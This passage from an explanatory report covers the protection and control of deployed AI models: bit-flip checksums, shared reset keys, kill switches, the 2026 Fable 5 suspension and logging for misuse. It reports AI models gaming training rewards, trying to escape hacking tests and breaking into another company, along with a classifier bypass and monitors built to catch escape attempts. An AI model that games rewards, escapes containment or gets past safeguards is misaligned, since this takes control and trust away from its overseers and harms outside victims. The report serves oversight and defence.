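first bit = ⌊M/256⌋ mod 2 and second bit = ⌊M/128⌋ mod 2

M is the sum of the weights in the group, ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down, and mod 2 gives 0 for an even number and 1 for an odd one. If a group contains 5, −3, 12 and 7, the sum is 21 and both bits are 0. If an attacker turns the 5 into −123, the sum falls to −107 and both bits become 1. The processor compares them with the original checksum in its secure memory, finds the mismatch and sets all four weights to zero. Zeroing the group works because most weights are close to zero, so losing a small group does much less harm than keeping one huge wrong value.

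Two flips in the same group can cancel out if one adds 128 to the sum and the other subtracts 128. RADAR makes this harder to arrange by building each group from widely spaced weights and using a secret key to reverse some of their signs before adding them up. On average, it detected about 96% of flips in ResNet-18.

| Model and pictures | Before the attack | After 10 flips | After repair, small groups | After repair, large groups |
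|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, ImageNet | 69.79% | 0.18% | 66.33% (128 weights) | 60.69% (512 weights) |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 90.15% | 18.01% | 81.07% (8 weights) | 61.32% (32 weights) |

According to the paper's summary, repair brings ResNet-18's accuracy back above 69%, but the best result listed after ten bit flips is 66.33%. That is still a large recovery, and the method added less than 2% to the running time in a simulation. With groups of 512 weights, the checksums took up 5.6 kilobytes. A language model with eight billion weights would need about 4 megabytes at the same rate, though Li and colleagues tested only image models.

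RADAR is a stopgap for one kind of attack. It assumes the attacker can't change the secure memory or the operating system's core, and it is much less reliable when an attacker flips less important bits. An intruder who controls the whole server could turn RADAR off. The operator still has to load a clean copy of the weights afterwards.

### Requiring two people to approve a reset

A developer can require two of three named people to approve a reset by splitting a secret between them. Adi Shamir, a cryptographer, published a way to do this in 1979. Suppose the secret is 5. The developer picks a random number, 3, and draws this line:

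y = 5 + 3x (mod 17)

"Mod 17" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 17. The three people receive the values of y at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 8, 11 and 14. Any two of them can work out the slope of the line and follow it back to x = 0, where y is the secret:

- first and second: slope = (11 − 8) / 1 = 3, and 8 − 3 = 5
- first and third: slope = (14 − 8) / 2 = 3, and 8 − 3 = 5
- second and third: slope = (14 − 11) / 1 = 3, and 11 − (2 × 3) = 5

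One share reveals nothing about the secret. The third person knows that 14 is on the line at x = 3, but exactly one slope fits each possible secret from 0 to 16. With ordinary whole numbers, the third person could work out that the secret was 14 minus a multiple of 3, which would rule out most possibilities. A real system would use a prime number with dozens of digits instead of 17, so that nobody could guess the secret.

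This method suits a backup of the key that decrypts the weights, because somebody eventually has to reassemble the whole key. For approving a reset, it is usually better to give each person a separate signing key and have the machine check for two signatures. The full secret then never exists on one computer where an intruder could copy it, and the log shows who approved the reset.

Either way, the developer has to balance the risk of losing keys against the risk of someone stealing them. Suppose each person has a 5% chance of losing a key in a given year and, separately, a 5% chance of an intruder getting hold of it:

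| Approvals needed | Chance that too few keys remain | Chance that an intruder has enough |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 3 | 0.01% | 14.3% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.7% | 0.7% |
| 3 of 3 | 14.3% | 0.01% |

Two of three is a good compromise on these figures, but the figures hold only if the losses are independent. If all three people keep their keys in the same office, one fire or burglary could affect every key.

When one person loses a share, the other two can recover the secret and draw a new line through it. With a slope of 9, for example, the new shares would be 14, 6 and 15. An old share doesn't work with a new one, but two old shares still reveal the secret, so everyone has to destroy their old shares. If a thief may have two shares, the developer needs to change the secret itself. If two people lose their shares before anyone replaces them, the secret can't be recovered.

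Cryptography can't show whether someone approved a reset willingly. If two of three people must approve it, threatening one is not enough, and keeping the three in different cities makes it harder to threaten two at once. The developer could also give each person a duress code, which appears to work normally but alerts the others. A delay of several hours between approval and restart would give them time to cancel the restart, if the hospital can manage without the model for that long.

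### How Anthropic resumed its tests and training in 2026

In the summer of 2026, Anthropic paused some of its hacking tests and training because of break-ins by its own models, then restarted the work in stages. The staged restart is an example of the last step of a restoration, though it followed a fault in Anthropic's own controls rather than an attack by an outside intruder.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes smaller problems that the company dealt with earlier in the year. In February, the company found that Mythos Preview was learning to earn rewards in training without properly doing its tasks. Anthropic went back to a copy of the model from before the behaviour appeared, losing three days of training. It also changed the training tasks, because the model would otherwise have learned the behaviour again.

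In April it froze changes to its training environments, the simulated settings in which models practise tasks, for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of those in use for faults, and each of these had to be repaired and pass a new review before it could return to training.

After the incidents it disclosed in July, Anthropic set separate conditions for each kind of work:

| Paused work | Condition for restarting | Status on 31 August |
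|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's own hacking tests of unreleased models | Monitoring that blocks escape attempts; stronger isolation for high-risk tests | Running |
| Outside partners' hacking tests of unreleased models | New rules on isolation, permitted targets and monitoring | Running |
| Most of the higher-risk training environments | Similar monitoring, adapted for training | Running |
| Some high-risk environments | Manual review | Paused |
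| Other environments | An improved version of the monitoring | Paused |

The table's third row needs qualifying because Anthropic said that most of its reinforcement learning (training through rewards) had resumed but did not say how many of the higher-risk environments that included.

The new monitor checks a model's actions before they run. If the model is trying to escape or has unexpectedly reached the internet, the monitor blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Before each test, outside partners must check that the isolation works, partly by asking the model to try to escape under close supervision. They must also confirm that the task is solvable, because a model given an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around the rules.

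Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) noted that OpenAI had also paused some work over safety concerns. OpenAI kept many projects involving the Astra models paused until it could move them to stricter security, and it moved safety and alignment work first. This order makes sense if the research helps make the rest of the restart safer, although safety research can itself involve running a dangerous model.

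Anthropic's stages are a sensible example for other operators, but the evidence that they worked comes from Anthropic. The company was planning an independent review with METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. It also admitted that its staff had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about training environments as false alarms, which left faulty environments in use for longer. In a follow-up, Anthropic said that its pre-release checks had not revealed how serious the models' misbehaviour could be. It has since added tests for that behaviour, including a deliberately misconfigured hacking exercise that the model can't solve within the rules.

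## Who can switch off a deployed AI system, and what happens when they do?

A vendor can usually stop a model within hours if it runs on the vendor's own computers, but may have no way to stop one that runs on a customer's. Anthropic faced both situations in 2026. In March it told a court that it could not switch off the copies of Claude on the Pentagon's systems. In June it switched off two newer models for every customer on the day it received a government order.

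### Whose computers the model runs on

The hospital could use its summarising model by sending requests to the developer's service, renting the model through a cloud company that has an agreement with the developer, or running a copy on its own server.

| | Developer's service | Cloud company's service | Hospital's own server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can stop the model | The developer | The cloud company, and often the developer | The hospital |
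| How a repair reaches users | The developer installs it once | The cloud company may have to install it too | The hospital has to install it |
| If the developer withdraws the model | The hospital loses it at once | The hospital loses it when the cloud company acts | The hospital can keep running its copy |

Running its own copy protects the hospital if the developer goes out of business, changes its terms or receives a government order. But it also makes the hospital responsible for repairs. If the developer discovers a prompt that makes the model reveal patients' names, it can block that prompt on its own service the same day, but the prompt will keep working on the hospital's copy until the hospital's staff install the fix.

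An expiring licence would give the developer some control over the hospital's copy. However, the hospital would then depend on the developer again, which it may have wanted to avoid by running its own copy.

### Fable 5 and the order of 12 June

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that they are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few Project Glasswing partners for defensive work. Fable 5 was for general use, so Anthropic added classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that block requests and answers that look like dangerous hacking. It deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless.

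Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's top investors, found a way around these safeguards and told Anthropic. According to Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, the government learned of it on 11 June, when Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the problem during a call with White House officials about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who was leading the government's response to Mythos because of the danger to the financial system. Jassy told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of all the leading models, not only Anthropic's.

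The next day, officials told Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the models, and the Commerce Department set a 90-minute deadline. Anthropic received an order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time to stop all foreign nationals from using either model, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order applied inside and outside the United States and included Anthropic's foreign employees.

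This was formally a licence requirement, but it worked as a ban because Anthropic had no licence. In the letter quoted in The Straits Times' *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic to apply for a licence before giving either model to any foreign person anywhere, and threatened civil and criminal penalties if it failed to comply.

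### Why an order about foreigners cut off everyone

US export rules treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export (a "deemed export"), even if both people are in California. To obey the order and keep serving Americans, Anthropic would have needed to know every user's nationality.

Anthropic said it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, and the order took effect immediately. The hospital's API key, for instance, would be the same whether an American or a Canadian nurse was using the program. Anthropic therefore disabled both models for all customers. Its other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, stayed available.

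A service that had already verified its users' nationalities and recorded them in login tokens could have refused only the users covered by the order. But verifying everyone's nationality in case of such an order would be expensive and intrusive. Approving whole organisations is easier, and the government did this when it later let some Mythos 5 users back in.

The order was intended to prevent cyberattacks, but at least for a while it also took Mythos 5 away from organisations that were using it to defend against such attacks by finding and fixing flaws in their own software.

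### The government's reasons and Anthropic's objections

The government did not publish a full explanation. In his letter, Lutnick noted a risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could use the models, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). Bloomberg, which also saw the letter, reported that he gave no basis for the need for restrictions. Both accounts can be true if he named the users he feared without giving evidence that they had used the models or were about to.

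Anthropic believed the order was really about the method Amazon's researchers had found. It said the method amounted to asking Fable 5 to read some code and fix any flaws. It also said that officials had described the problem only verbally, and that the demonstration it reviewed had found a few minor, known flaws.

Anthropic later tested other models, and several less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Fable 5 had also written code showing how an attacker could exploit one of the flaws, and every model in the test could do this too, including the older Claude Haiku 4.5.

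These tests are good evidence that the bypass did not unlock any unusual hacking ability. But they come from Anthropic, which wanted its product back on sale, and they cover only one bypass. Anthropic expected users to find others, and said that probably no developer could make a model perfectly resistant to jailbreaks.

The company also objected that a narrow jailbreak should not lead to the recall of a product used by hundreds of millions of people. It argued that applying this standard to every developer would essentially halt the release of new models. Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process, set out in law and based on technical facts. A person close to the company told Reuters that officials had tested Fable 5 and approved its release only days earlier.

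Others doubted the order's legal basis. Lutnick relied on a 2018 law about exports of emerging technology, and an export-control expert told Reuters that the department had never used that power. Experts also pointed out that foreign customers usually use an AI model over the internet without receiving a copy, and that export regulations don't control such remote access. Anthropic complied and negotiated, so the June dispute appears to have left the legal question open.

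More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position. The order also puzzled some supporters of strict export controls on AI. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California says in The Straits Times' *Amazon voiced concerns about Anthropic AI models before US government’s crackdown* that it was "not well thought-out", because it even stopped Canadians and Britons at Anthropic from doing research.

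### How the two models came back

On 26 June the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations that, according to MeriTalk's *Commerce Lifts Export Restrictions on Anthropic AI Models*, operate and defend critical infrastructure. The Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on Anthropic's own services the next day. Anthropic promised to restore it on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft cloud platforms as quickly as possible. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days before the order and was then unavailable for more than two weeks.

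The model returned with a new classifier, which Anthropic said blocked the reported technique in over 99% of cases. When the classifier blocks a request, the service tells the user and sends the request to Opus 4.8. This disables one kind of work without interrupting the rest, but the new classifier also flags harmless coding requests more often than the old one did.

Anthropic had a 90-minute deadline, which was enough time to switch the models off but not to repair them. For the repair, it had to train a classifier, and the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the old and new safeguards. According to Anthropic, the centre's researchers agreed that both sets of safeguards were extraordinarily strong.

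Lutnick said that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gokkoyun, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*). But a classifier that blocks a hacking technique doesn't check who is asking. The public terms of Fable 5's return did little to identify foreign military users, which suggests that the government cared more about the jailbreak than about users' nationality, or that Anthropic's other promises satisfied the government.

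Those promises included giving officials earlier access to powerful new models and their safeguards, and telling them quickly about serious jailbreaks. Anthropic also began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a way to score jailbreaks by four criteria:

- how much ability the jailbreak adds beyond existing tools
- how many kinds of attack it helps with
- how easily someone can turn it into an attack
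- how easily someone can find out about it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first criterion, because weaker models could do the same work. It might score higher on the third and fourth, because it involved little more than asking the model to fix some code. Officials and developers could therefore agree on all four scores but disagree about withdrawing the model, unless they had also agreed on how to weight the criteria.

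### What a sudden withdrawal does to customers

Companies that had built Fable 5 into their software could lose service even if all their staff were American. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) describes the order as the first known case of the US applying export controls to a specific leading AI model, and advises companies to look for every program that might call the two models.

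Programs that automatically adopt the newest model were especially exposed. If the hospital had set its summarising program to use the latest Claude model, the program might have switched to Fable 5 on Tuesday and stopped working on Friday evening. A program fixed to Opus 4.8 would have kept working.

A fallback model reduces this risk, but the hospital has to test it in advance, because a different model might leave out an allergy that the usual one always mentions. A fallback from the same developer won't help if an order covers all of that developer's models. The hospital could use a second vendor or keep a small model on its own server, although it would then have another system to secure.

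The order may also have created a legal problem for customers. If the hospital's software passed requests from foreign employees to a controlled model, the hospital itself might have been making deemed exports. It would have needed to identify who was using the model through each of its programs, including automated ones that act for many people.

### The Pentagon's fear of a hidden switch

The US military worried that a vendor might stop a model it relied on. According to The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* (2026), Anthropic had a $200 million Pentagon contract and was the first developer of leading AI models to put them on classified government networks. Anthropic did not allow Claude to be used for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission for "all lawful use", and Anthropic refused.

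On 27 February 2026 President Donald Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that they would remove Anthropic from the federal supply chain. Hegseth formally declared the company a supply chain risk on 3 March. The Pentagon then ordered its staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days and barred contractors from using them in Pentagon work. In *Where things stand with the Department of War* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the declaration did not affect contractors' use of Claude for other customers.

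The Pentagon had been using Claude to analyse data, write memos and help draw up battle plans. According to AI News' *Anthropic denies it could sabotage AI tools during war* (2026), government lawyers argued that Anthropic could disrupt military operations by cutting off access or sending harmful updates if it disapproved of how the military used Claude. The fear was reasonable in principle, because a vendor that hosts a model can do both.

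But the Pentagon's copies were on its own systems. In a sworn statement, Anthropic's Thiyagu Ramasamy denied that the company kept "any back door or remote 'kill switch'" and said its staff could not log into a military system to modify the model. According to Axios, Anthropic added in its April filing that the Pentagon could test models before deploying them.

Testing can reveal whether an update makes Claude worse at the military's intended tasks, but it can't rule out a hidden trigger in the weights, because nobody can try every possible input. The Pentagon therefore had to trust part of Anthropic's denial, and a sworn statement is only moderately strong evidence for a claim like this. But the government seems to have had little evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its own product.

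The Pentagon could stop using Claude whenever it chose, but it allowed up to 180 days for the removal even though it had declared an urgent national security interest. It presumably needed that time to replace the model in its daily work. An immediate shutdown can be too disruptive even for a customer with full control of its copy.

### Two courts, two answers

Anthropic sued in California and in Washington, D.C., because the government had relied on two different laws. In August, Judge Rita Lin ruled for the company in California. She called the government's record "slim" in her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The law in her case defines a supply chain risk as sabotage or subversion by an adversary, and she held that this did not cover a company openly enforcing its contract terms.

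Lin also found that the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic for criticising it. According to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, she saw nothing in Anthropic's actions to suggest that it would sabotage Claude.

The federal appeals court in Washington was less sympathetic and had already refused to suspend the Pentagon's decision while the case continued. The judges weighed a limited financial loss to one company against the problem of courts managing the military's supply of AI during an active conflict, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

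At a hearing on 19 May, Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao asked whether the court could second-guess Hegseth at all. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026) reported that they also suggested two grounds for the decision: AI tools are unpredictable, and the government didn't trust the vendor. Neither ground depends on Anthropic having a remote switch.

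On 25 September the court ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. The law in this case covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" a product. Katsas, writing for the majority, held that Anthropic manipulates Claude when it trains the model to refuse certain tasks. According to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), the judges had no reason to doubt the company's good intentions but held that its motives did not matter.

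Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson disagreed. She wrote that the law did not treat a contractor's honest enforcement of its restrictions as this kind of risk.

The denial of a kill switch matters less under the majority's reasoning. A refusal trained into the weights needs no connection to Anthropic, so it works even on a classified network. A customer that depends on a vendor for its next model also has reason to worry about what the vendor will train that model to refuse. But most large developers train refusals into their models, so the majority's interpretation could cover ordinary safety training. The Pentagon would still have to find that excluding a vendor was necessary and that no milder measure was reasonably available.

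The September ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude and barring contractors from using it in defence work. It doesn't ban Anthropic's products from the rest of the government. Lin's decision under the other law remained in effect, and Anthropic said it was considering further review.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would change

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July 2026 in response to the Hugging Face breach. The bill would require developers to be able to throttle, suspend or shut down their systems, according to Lieu's office (*Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). The Department of Homeland Security would write the detailed rules within 90 days of the bill becoming law.

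A system would have to meet two tests. Training it must have cost more than $100 million in computing at US cloud prices, and the company offering it to others must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous year. The company would report serious incidents to the department within 15 days. The table compares the bill with the order that Anthropic received in June:

| | Order on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | AI Kill Switch Act |
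|---|---|---|
| Who gives the order | Commerce Secretary | Homeland Security Secretary, after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence |
| Grounds | Export controls for national security | The system can cause catastrophic harm |
| Possible measures | A licence requirement for foreign users | A range, from suspending one account or disabling one capability to stopping the model |
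| Who carries it out | Anthropic | The developer |
| How to challenge it | Apply for a licence or negotiate | Ask for reconsideration within 48 hours, then go to court |
| Penalties | Civil and criminal | Up to $20 million a day for defying an emergency order; up to $2 million a day for other violations |

The bill's range of measures could have let officials tell Anthropic in June to disable only Fable 5's help with finding software flaws and leave the rest running. It is unclear whether the jailbreak would have justified any order under the bill, because finding a few minor flaws falls far short of catastrophic harm. Officials could still have used export controls instead, unless Congress had also limited those powers.

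The maximum fine of $20 million would be severe for a company near the revenue threshold, which would earn about $1.4 million a day from the system. It would be a weaker deterrent for a system earning more than $7.3 billion a year, because a day's revenue would exceed the fine.

In November, while the bill was in the House Homeland Security Committee, House Democrats elected Lieu chair of their caucus, their fourth-highest post. Broadband Breakfast reported that he wanted Congress to pass the bill before its term ended in early January. If it doesn't, he will have to introduce the bill again. In September the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, had said Congress couldn't rush AI legislation, and Trump had called the claim that AI would destroy the world a "hoax".

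WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) describes a rival to the Kill Switch Act, the bipartisan Frontier Act, which would let the Commerce Secretary suspend or restrict AI development at a company whose actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". The Frontier Act would also create a system of independent audits, which might find a danger before anyone needed a shutdown. But as introduced, it would stop states from adding their own requirements in several areas, including incident reporting. Lieu opposes federal rules that would prevent states from going further.

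### Supporters and critics

Lieu argues that powerful AI systems can go rogue or resist human control, and that the government needs clear authority to shut them down. Asianet Newsable lists several AI safety groups among the bill's supporters, including ControlAI and Americans for Responsible Innovation. The events of July support part of his argument, because OpenAI's agents did break into another company. But OpenAI's main failure was noticing the attack too late, and the events don't show that it lacked a way to stop its agents or needed an order to do so.

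The bill might not have covered that breach. It applies to systems that companies offer to others, and it excludes incidents during "red-teaming or other structured testing". The Hugging Face attack began in such a test and involved a model that OpenAI had not released. The exclusion sensibly spares companies from reporting every simulated attack as an emergency, but it would be better if it stopped applying once a test affected someone outside it.

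The revenue test may also exclude new and free models. Fable 5 had been on sale for three days when the Commerce Department acted, so it could not have met the test if each model's revenue is counted separately, though it might have if a developer's models are counted together. A developer that gives away a model's weights may never earn $500 million from it, and copies that anyone can download are the hardest to stop. The public could therefore believe that the government has a kill switch for dangerous AI when the switch works only on the largest companies' paid services.

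The 15-day limit for reporting is also long for an emergency such as a theft of weights.

Adam Thierer's objection that officials would misuse the power looks stronger after the Pentagon dispute. Lin found that the government had used a national security label to punish a company for criticising it, and a future administration could use a shutdown order in the same way. But the Fable 5 order also supports the case for the new law, because the government cut off a leading model without it. A statute with defined grounds and a right to go to court might limit officials more than the present arrangement does, though much would depend on how quickly a court could act.

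A shutdown order can also distort competition. While Fable 5 was unavailable, customers could turn to rival models that Anthropic said could find the same flaws. Nolan described the controls as an existential threat to Anthropic, which was preparing to go public. That threat eased when the controls ended within three weeks, but the company might have lost customers permanently under a longer order. An investor gave the warning in this case, but a competitor that stands to gain from a shutdown could give the next one, so officials should test such a claim before acting on it if the danger leaves them time.

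### Who should hold the switch

In 2026 the Pentagon feared that Anthropic could switch off the model it relied on, and wanted the model to keep running even if the vendor objected. The Commerce Department wanted to be able to stop the vendor's service regardless of what customers thought, and it made use of a switch that year. Two members of Congress proposed requiring one. These positions differed because each was a response to worries about a different party.

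A law requiring developers to be able to stop every copy of a model would make these aims conflict. Under such a law, Anthropic would have had to build the remote switch that the Pentagon feared and the company swore it didn't have. Lawmakers could avoid this by exempting copies on military networks, or by letting the customer hold the switch and prove to officials that it works.

The hospital and its developer could divide control over the hospital's copy in four ways:

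| Who can stop the model | What this protects against | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital alone | A developer that cuts off a service patients need | The hospital keeps running a model it should stop |
| The developer alone | A hospital that ignores a serious danger | The developer stops the model in a commercial dispute |
| Either one | Delay or refusal by the other | An intruder at either organisation can cause a shutdown |
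| Only both together | A hasty decision by one of them | Either can block an urgent shutdown |

The hospital should probably control the off switch for a model that monitors patients' heart rhythms, because its staff can arrange other care before turning the model off. The developer could still warn the hospital of a flaw and send a fix. A contract could require the developer to give notice before withdrawing support, and the hospital could keep a tested replacement.

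The case for outside control is stronger for a model that can break into computer networks. If it escapes, most of the victims will have no contract with the developer or the customer, so neither can be relied on to put the victims' interests first. A regulator should then be able to order a shutdown, but it should start with the narrowest measure that would contain the danger and give its evidence to a court soon afterwards.

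## What do these checks protect about users, and what do they expose?

Access control protects an AI system's users as well as the model. It keeps strangers away from what users have typed, uploaded and connected. But the checks also collect information about users, so a stricter check can leave more for an intruder to steal.

### What an intruder finds in an account

Suppose a thief logs in as one of the hospital's nurses:

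| What the account holds | What the thief gains | What revoking her credential won't undo |
|---|---|---|
| Conversations | Patients' details, and anything she asked in confidence | The thief keeps a copy |
| Uploaded files | Whole documents, such as discharge letters | The thief keeps a copy |
| An agent's stored memory | A ready-made summary of her work, habits and colleagues | False notes stay until someone deletes them |
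| Accounts the agent can act through | The power to send messages or change records in her name | Messages already sent and changes already made |

A thief can do the most damage through the user's connected accounts, because getting into them may not require a password. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes dots as always-on agents that each have their own computer and work across whatever apps the user connects. Anyone who could give orders to such an agent might reach the user's email and calendar through it.

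An administrator's credential can expose the data of everyone at a company. Anthropic's *Claude enterprise solutions* describes how a company's own programs can collect its staff's activity logs, chats, files and projects. Companies use this access to look for leaks and misuse. Anthropic also lists outside security firms that can receive the activity feed, and each firm a customer connects is another place the data could leak from.

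Some locks protect users only from people nearby. ChatGPT's Locked Chats feature hides chosen conversations behind a four-digit PIN, which helps on a shared computer. It adds no end-to-end encryption and doesn't change how long OpenAI keeps the conversations, according to The Geek's *OpenAI добавила защиту личных переписок в ChatGPT*.

### What the checks collect

A service that vets its users may hold their passport photographs, selfies, home addresses and dates of birth. If these records are stolen, users can't replace their faces or dates of birth as they could a password. The service's login system also records network addresses, which give a rough location, and device identifiers, which link one session to the next. Its misuse monitors may need the users' conversations as well.

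In October 2025 the chat platform Discord announced that an intruder had broken into systems used by one of its customer-service contractors. The contractor's work included appeals from users whom an age check had wrongly classed as too young. Discord said that about 70,000 people might have had photographs of their government IDs exposed. The intruder also reached some users' names, email addresses, IP addresses, messages to support staff and the last four digits of payment cards. Discord denied the attackers' claim that they had far more ID photographs.

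Specialist identity checkers have made mistakes too. In 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that AU10TIX, which checked identities for companies including TikTok and Uber, had left an administrator's login details exposed online for more than a year. Those details gave access to a system with links to images of people's identity documents. AU10TIX said it had no evidence that anyone had misused the data, and nobody published a count of the people affected.

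The Discord photographs could be stolen because someone had kept them after reviewing them. A service usually needs only the result of an identity check, such as "approved on 3 March", and can delete the document once any appeal is over. Deletion doesn't protect the document during the check, and some laws require businesses to keep copies.

The hospital can also avoid giving the developer its nurses' names. Anthropic's *API safeguards tools* suggests that customers attach a hashed identifier for the user to each request, so that Anthropic can trace misuse to one person. A plain hash may not hide who the nurse is. If the hospital's staff numbers run from 1 to 999, anyone can hash all 999 and see which result matches nurse 417's. The hospital should therefore mix into the hash a key that only it holds.

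### Thirty days of conversations

Many business customers had zero data retention, an arrangement under which the developer discards prompts and answers after processing them. Anthropic ended the arrangement for its most capable models when it released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic or the customer's cloud company would keep every prompt and answer for 30 days.

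Some attacks are visible only across many requests. In one kind of jailbreak, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden prompt, hoping that one will work. A monitor that checks each version without keeping a record may never detect the series. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* adds that thieves had misused enterprise customers' credentials, which is hard to detect without a record of how an account is normally used.

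This is a strong argument for keeping some data, but it doesn't establish how much. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out that Anthropic never argued for 30 days in particular. An attacker could also wait out the 30-day limit, since two requests sent 31 days apart would never be in storage together.

The retention policy weakened confidentiality considerably. A law firm or bank that had promised its clients that no outside company would store their information could not easily use Fable 5. Anthropic predicted in a report that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to ..." (quoted in Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*).

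The setting could also stay on after it was no longer needed. On Amazon's cloud platform, some teams turned on data sharing for a whole account to get Fable 5, then lost the model three days later when the government's order took it offline. InfoQ (2026) told those teams to restore the old setting, because withdrawing the model had not reset it.

### Who may read the logs

By default, no Anthropic staff can read the conversations the company keeps. A small group of approved reviewers can open one through a controlled process, for instance when an automated system has flagged it, and a log they can't alter records each time. When customers use a model through a cloud platform, the platform's staff may be the ones who review their conversations. According to AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*, Amazon keeps the Fable 5 data from its own platform, does not share it with the developer and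 may have its own staff review flagged traffic.

Putting the hash of each entry into the next one makes an access log hard to alter without detection. If a reviewer deletes Tuesday's entry, Wednesday's no longer matches what comes before it. An outsider should hold a copy of the latest hash, because otherwise someone in charge of the system could rebuild the whole chain. Such a log deters curious employees, but it can't record someone who reads the data without going through the logged system.

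None of these limits binds a court, so the surest protection against a demand for records is not to keep them. According to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, OpenAI had to produce 20 million user chats in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. Anthropic's 30-day rule has exceptions for flagged conversations and for data the law requires it to keep.

### Moving the records to the customer

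Anthropic announced a compromise, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), on 1 September 2026 and opened a public beta on 23 November. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) attributes the change to pressure from customers. However, in November Anthropic's *Covered Models* still listed at least 30 days' retention as the default, with temporary zero retention for eligible customers waiting to move to EFS.

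With EFS, the records go into cloud storage that the customer controls:

1. The service answers a request and writes an encrypted record to the customer's storage, then deletes its temporary copy.
2. The customer keeps the record for 30 days and holds the encryption key.
3. Automated software scans the stored records for patterns across many requests, such as signs of a stolen credential or an attempt to develop a biological weapon.
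4. If it finds one, it opens a "safety case", which lists the type of harm and the identifiers of the suspicious transcripts.
5. The customer's security staff investigate and report back to Anthropic.

Anthropic also receives an alert, but it can't open the conversations. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (2026), Amazon and Google run the monitoring on their own Claude services, so the data stays with them.

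This removes Anthropic's staff from the review, but Anthropic still learns from an alert that a particular customer has had, say, a suspected hacking case, even if the alarm is false. Exame's *Empresas poderão usar o Claude sem deixar dados com a Anthropic* (2026) reported that the records can contain the model's reasoning as well as the prompts and answers. They come in a protected format that even the customer's staff can't read directly. The hospital would therefore probably want its own record of conversations, which it would also have to protect.

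EFS doesn't cover uploaded files, the results of batch jobs or the session data of Anthropic's hosted agents, according to Abdullahi in *Anthropic’s Claude Misuse Beta*. It also excludes workspaces set up to comply with HIPAA, the US law on medical privacy, so an American hospital might not be able to use it for patients' notes.

The system also relies on the customer to act. Security staff are expected to respond to a case within seven days, which is slow if a thief is using a stolen credential. If the customer's own administrator is the wrongdoer, the warning may go to that administrator. Anthropic's alert and its checks on individual requests, which continue under EFS, partly address this.

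Customers can verify part of this arrangement themselves, because they can look in their own storage, control the key and read the cloud company's log of who used it. They can't see whether the service deleted its temporary copies. Anthropic says more than 100 customers helped design the system, and Bridgewater, Salesforce and Stripe tried it before the public beta. These firms had good reason to look closely, but they were chosen or volunteered, and the accounts of the launch mention no independent audit. Anthropic also hasn't published how much misuse EFS catches or how often it raises false alarms.

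Promises of zero retention sometimes fail. Abdullahi reports that OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many AI providers, dropped three of them after researchers found that some prompts had been exposed or sent through undisclosed third parties. It also removed 125 endpoints (the addresses programs send requests to) from its zero-retention list.

In August, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, an approach similar to EFS, in *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The system looks for misuse across related requests and sends OpenAI a narrowly defined safety signal but not the prompts, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

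### Private inference

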